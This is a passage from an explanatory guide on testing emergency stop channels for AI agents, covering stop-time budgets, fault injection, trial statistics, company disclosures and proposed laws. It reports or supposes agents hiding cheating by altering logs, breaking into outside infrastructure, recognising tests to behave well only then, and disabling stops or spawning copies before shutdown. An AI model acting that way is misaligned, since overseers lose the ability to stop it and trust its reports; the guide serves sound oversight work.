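Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, mainly by listing them and confirming that each one worked. That method could not reveal a missing control. Testers of a halt channel should therefore start from the ways an agent could do harm and identify what would stop it in each case.

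### Where the seconds go

An agent's time to stop runs from its first harmful act to the end of all the activity it caused. Suppose the agent that keeps a website's tests passing starts deleting customer records at five actions a second.

| Stage | Seconds | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: a monitor raises an alarm | 20 | 100 |
| Decision: a person reads it and orders a stop | 60 | 300 |
| Delivery: the order reaches the agent's machines | 2 | 10 |
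| Wind-down: the last process ends | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 435 |

The stopping mechanism accounts for only 7 of the 87 seconds. If engineers made delivery and wind-down instantaneous, the agent would still take 400 actions before stopping. If the alarm paused the agent automatically and a person then decided whether to resume it, the total would fall to 27 seconds and 135 actions.

Real budgets can be much longer. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's target since the July break-in is to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff receive an urgent page and can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent taking five actions a second could take 18,000 in that hour.

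An hour may still be soon enough if the alarm comes early. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown, which could avoid having to wait for a person.

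### Running the test

The tester begins by writing a claim that the test could prove false. For the website agent, it might read:

- When the operator orders a stop, everything the agent started, on any machine, ends within 7 seconds.
- If the controller, the network or the harness has failed, everything ends within 40 seconds.
- Nobody else's work stops.

The tester should also decide in advance how to count unclear results. When Lee and colleagues tested stop texts on websites, they counted an agent as halted only if it issued a final stop action or kept refusing through the harness's retries without taking another step in the task. Under the claim above, a process that ends after 7.4 seconds counts as a failure.

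A channel that stopped every agent in the building would satisfy the first two lines of the claim but not the last. A halt-channel test should therefore include neighbouring agents that must keep working and forged stop orders that the channel must reject.

Next, the tester stops the agent under full load, with the maximum number of sub-agents, busy processors and the longest permitted tool call under way. The clock should trigger the stop at a random moment. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recordings, but always between messages, so they couldn't test what happens when a request arrives in the middle of a ten-minute command.

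Then the tester breaks parts on purpose, first one at a time and then in pairs. If the agent runs under a 30-second lease, the results should look like this.

| What to break | How | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Kill it; in another trial, freeze it | The lease runs out and the agent stops |
| Network | Block traffic in one direction, then in both | The agent stops, and the controller reports "unknown" until it has proof |
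| Clock | Set the date back an hour; put the machine to sleep | The lease lasts no longer, and services refuse late requests |
| Harness | Freeze it while a background command runs | The stop ends the command too |
| Disk | Freeze the file system during a write | The channel reports a failed stop and uses the backup |
| Login service | Switch it off | The backup stop still works |

The tester has to measure all this from outside the agent. Li and colleagues found that a harness can report success while the process keeps running. An agent may also falsify the evidence. OpenAI found that models involved in the July incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

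One simple method uses a beacon, a small program that sends a numbered message to an outside server five times a second. The tester has the agent start one beacon in each place where its work could continue after the halt, such as a background command, a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a rented machine. The last message from each beacon shows when activity there ended, to within about a fifth of a second. Silence could also mean that the network failed, so the tester should check the list of running machines and processes from an account the agent can't use. The test should also continue until after any scheduled job is due, such as one set for 3 a.m.

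The tester should then compare agents that know about the stop with agents that don't. Both groups get the same tasks and stops, but one group also finds the shutdown time in a calendar. The tester should measure what the agents do before and during the stop, including irreversible actions, work handed to other agents, requests for more time and false notes left for a later session. Small differences take many runs to detect. If 2 percent of uninformed agents and 6 percent of informed ones hand work to other agents, the tester needs about 370 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

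People need testing too, since the decision took most of the time in the example. Perez mentions pilots who continue an unstable approach when they should break off and go around. A drill that starts with an instruction to press the button doesn't test for this kind of failure. A better drill is to send the person on call an ambiguous alarm, without warning, and time the response. A harder drill could use another of Perez's scenarios, in which an assistant drifts from its task in steps that each look reasonable, so no single step triggers an alarm.

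Tests can cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. A halt-channel test therefore needs its own credentials and test copies of outside services, and someone has to confirm afterwards that nothing from the test is still running.

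The tester repeats the test after every change to the model, harness, prompts, tools, permissions or machines. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a security gap. Running the full test each time would be slow, so an operator can run a short automatic version after small changes and the full one before deploying a new model or harness.

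### How many successes are enough

Suppose each stop fails independently with probability p. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, 300 trials would all succeed with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For larger n, again with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence level.

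| Trials, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A stop that fails almost half the time could still succeed in five trials out of five. Five successes do show that the stop can work, and five failures are enough to show that something is badly wrong.

One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the tester would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 percent. If engineers repair the fault, they have changed the channel, so the count should start again.

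The number of relevant trials can also be smaller than the total. If the agent had already finished its work in 60 of the 300 trials, only 240 tested the stop. If the tester spreads 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of fault, each kind gets 30, so the limit for any one kind, such as a broken network, is 9.5 percent. The 1 percent figure applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test, which may differ from that in real emergencies.

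### Faults that appear between tests

A channel that passes 300 trials in January may be broken by June. Safety engineers have a standard formula for protective devices that normally do nothing, such as relief valves. Let λ be the average number of undetected failures a year and T the time between tests in years. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. It grows to about λT just before the next test, so the average chance of failure on demand is approximately

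λT/2.

Suppose λ is 0.1, meaning one hidden failure every ten years on average. With yearly tests, the device will fail on about 0.1 × 1/2, or 5 percent, of the occasions when someone needs it. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4 percent.

The formula assumes that each test detects every fault and that someone repairs it at once. If the monthly test finds only 90 percent of faults and a full yearly test finds the rest, the average is

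0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.9%.

This is about twice as high, and more than half of it comes from faults that the monthly test misses. For a halt channel, these faults might include a rented machine that nobody checks.

Nobody has a reliable value of λ for agents' halt channels, so the formula is more useful for comparing test schedules than for predicting a failure rate. It also assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate. But Knight's stop failed because of a change made in 2005, and a test right after that change could have revealed the fault seven years before the losses.

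### When the agent can recognise a test

Both calculations assume that failures are equally likely whether or not a test is taking place. Volkswagen violated this assumption with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The laboratory results didn't show how much such a car polluted on the road, no matter how many tests it passed.

An agent could do the same without being programmed to. Suppose it recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Of 300 successful trials, only 30 then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. If the agent recognises every test, the trials set no limit. The tester usually doesn't know how many of the tests the agent recognises.

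The formula for hidden faults has the same weakness. If an agent disabled the channel only when it was about to do harm, the channel would fail exactly when a stop was needed. Every monthly test would still succeed, so λ would appear close to zero.

This problem affects some measurements more than others. Pausing a virtual machine works the same way whether or not the agent believes the shutdown is real, so those trials remain good evidence about the pause itself. They are weaker evidence that everything the agent started has stopped, because an agent might start copies elsewhere only when it expects a real shutdown.

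The tester can avoid part of the problem by replacing the model with a script that does the worst things the tester can think of. The script might try to kill the program that delivers the stop, restart itself or schedule a job for later. It can't recognise a test, so the trials show whether the channel can withstand those actions. They don't cover tricks the tester hasn't thought of. To find more of these, the tester can have a capable model try to escape the stop, much as OpenAI recommends using AI agents to keep attacking a company's own defences.

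An operator can also make stops routine by pausing working agents at random several times a week. A pause then no longer suggests a test, and the results come from real work. Routine pauses also shorten T in the formula. The drawbacks are some lost time and an occasional task that doesn't resume properly, though finding such a failure is useful.

Any test should use the same harness and prompts as real work. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that a production harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to break into other infrastructure during a hacking test by a factor of more than 100. A result from one setup may therefore be weak evidence about how the same model will behave in another.

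### What companies and lawmakers have published about drills

Companies have published little about full-stop drills. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, released survey answers from Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI. The institute had asked them, among other things, which parts of an emergency response they had in place.

| Capability | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
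|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Described a real use |
| Restrict a model's abilities worldwide, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Described the ability, but no test |
| Emergency plan with a named commander and round-the-clock staff | Yes | Not selected | Described plans and on-call staff |
| Full live drill in the past year | Not selected | Not selected | Not mentioned |

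OpenAI's real use was withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. That is better evidence than a rehearsal, but replacing one version of a chatbot with another is much easier than ending everything that a group of agents has started. The companies' answers are self-reported and more than a year old. OpenAI answered in its own words instead of selecting options, so it may have held a drill without mentioning it.

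Proposed US laws focus more on requiring a way to stop AI systems than on testing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the government to verify, by audit, inspection or similar means, that a developer had carried out a shutdown order, but it doesn't require regular drills. Developers would have to report interference with a lawful shutdown instruction unless it occurred during structured testing. This exemption removes one reason to avoid hard tests, but regulators might not learn the results.

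A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, could lead to common test methods. Introduced in September, it would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and best practices for controlling agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Until such standards exist, a reviewer has to judge each developer's evidence directly.

### Questions for a reviewer

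| Question | A bad answer, and what is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| What stops, and within what time? | "The agent shuts down promptly." No result could prove this false, and it leaves out sub-agents, scheduled jobs and rented machines. |
| When do you start the clock? | "When the operator presses the button." In the example above, this omits 80 of the 87 seconds. |
| How do you know that everything stopped? | "The harness confirmed it." The harness may be wrong, or the agent may have altered its records. |
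| What was the agent doing at the time? | "It was waiting for input." An idle agent is the easiest kind to stop. |
| What did you break during the test? | "Nothing. We wanted a clean result." Emergencies often begin with a broken part. |
| How many trials did you run? | "It worked all five times." The failure rate could still be over 40 percent. |
| What has changed since the last test? | "Only the model and a few tools." Either change could open a way around the stop. |
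| What do the main stop and the backup share? | "Both are in the same admin console." One fault or stolen password could disable both. |
| Who made the decision in the last drill? | "The whole team was standing by." The drill didn't measure how long one surprised person takes at night. |
| Could the agent tell that it was a test? | "It always complied, so that doesn't matter." It may have complied because it recognised the test. |
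| What else stopped? | "We didn't look." Operators will hesitate to use a stop if they don't know what it will shut down. |
| What faults have your tests found? | "None so far." The tests may be too easy, so ask to see the hardest one. |
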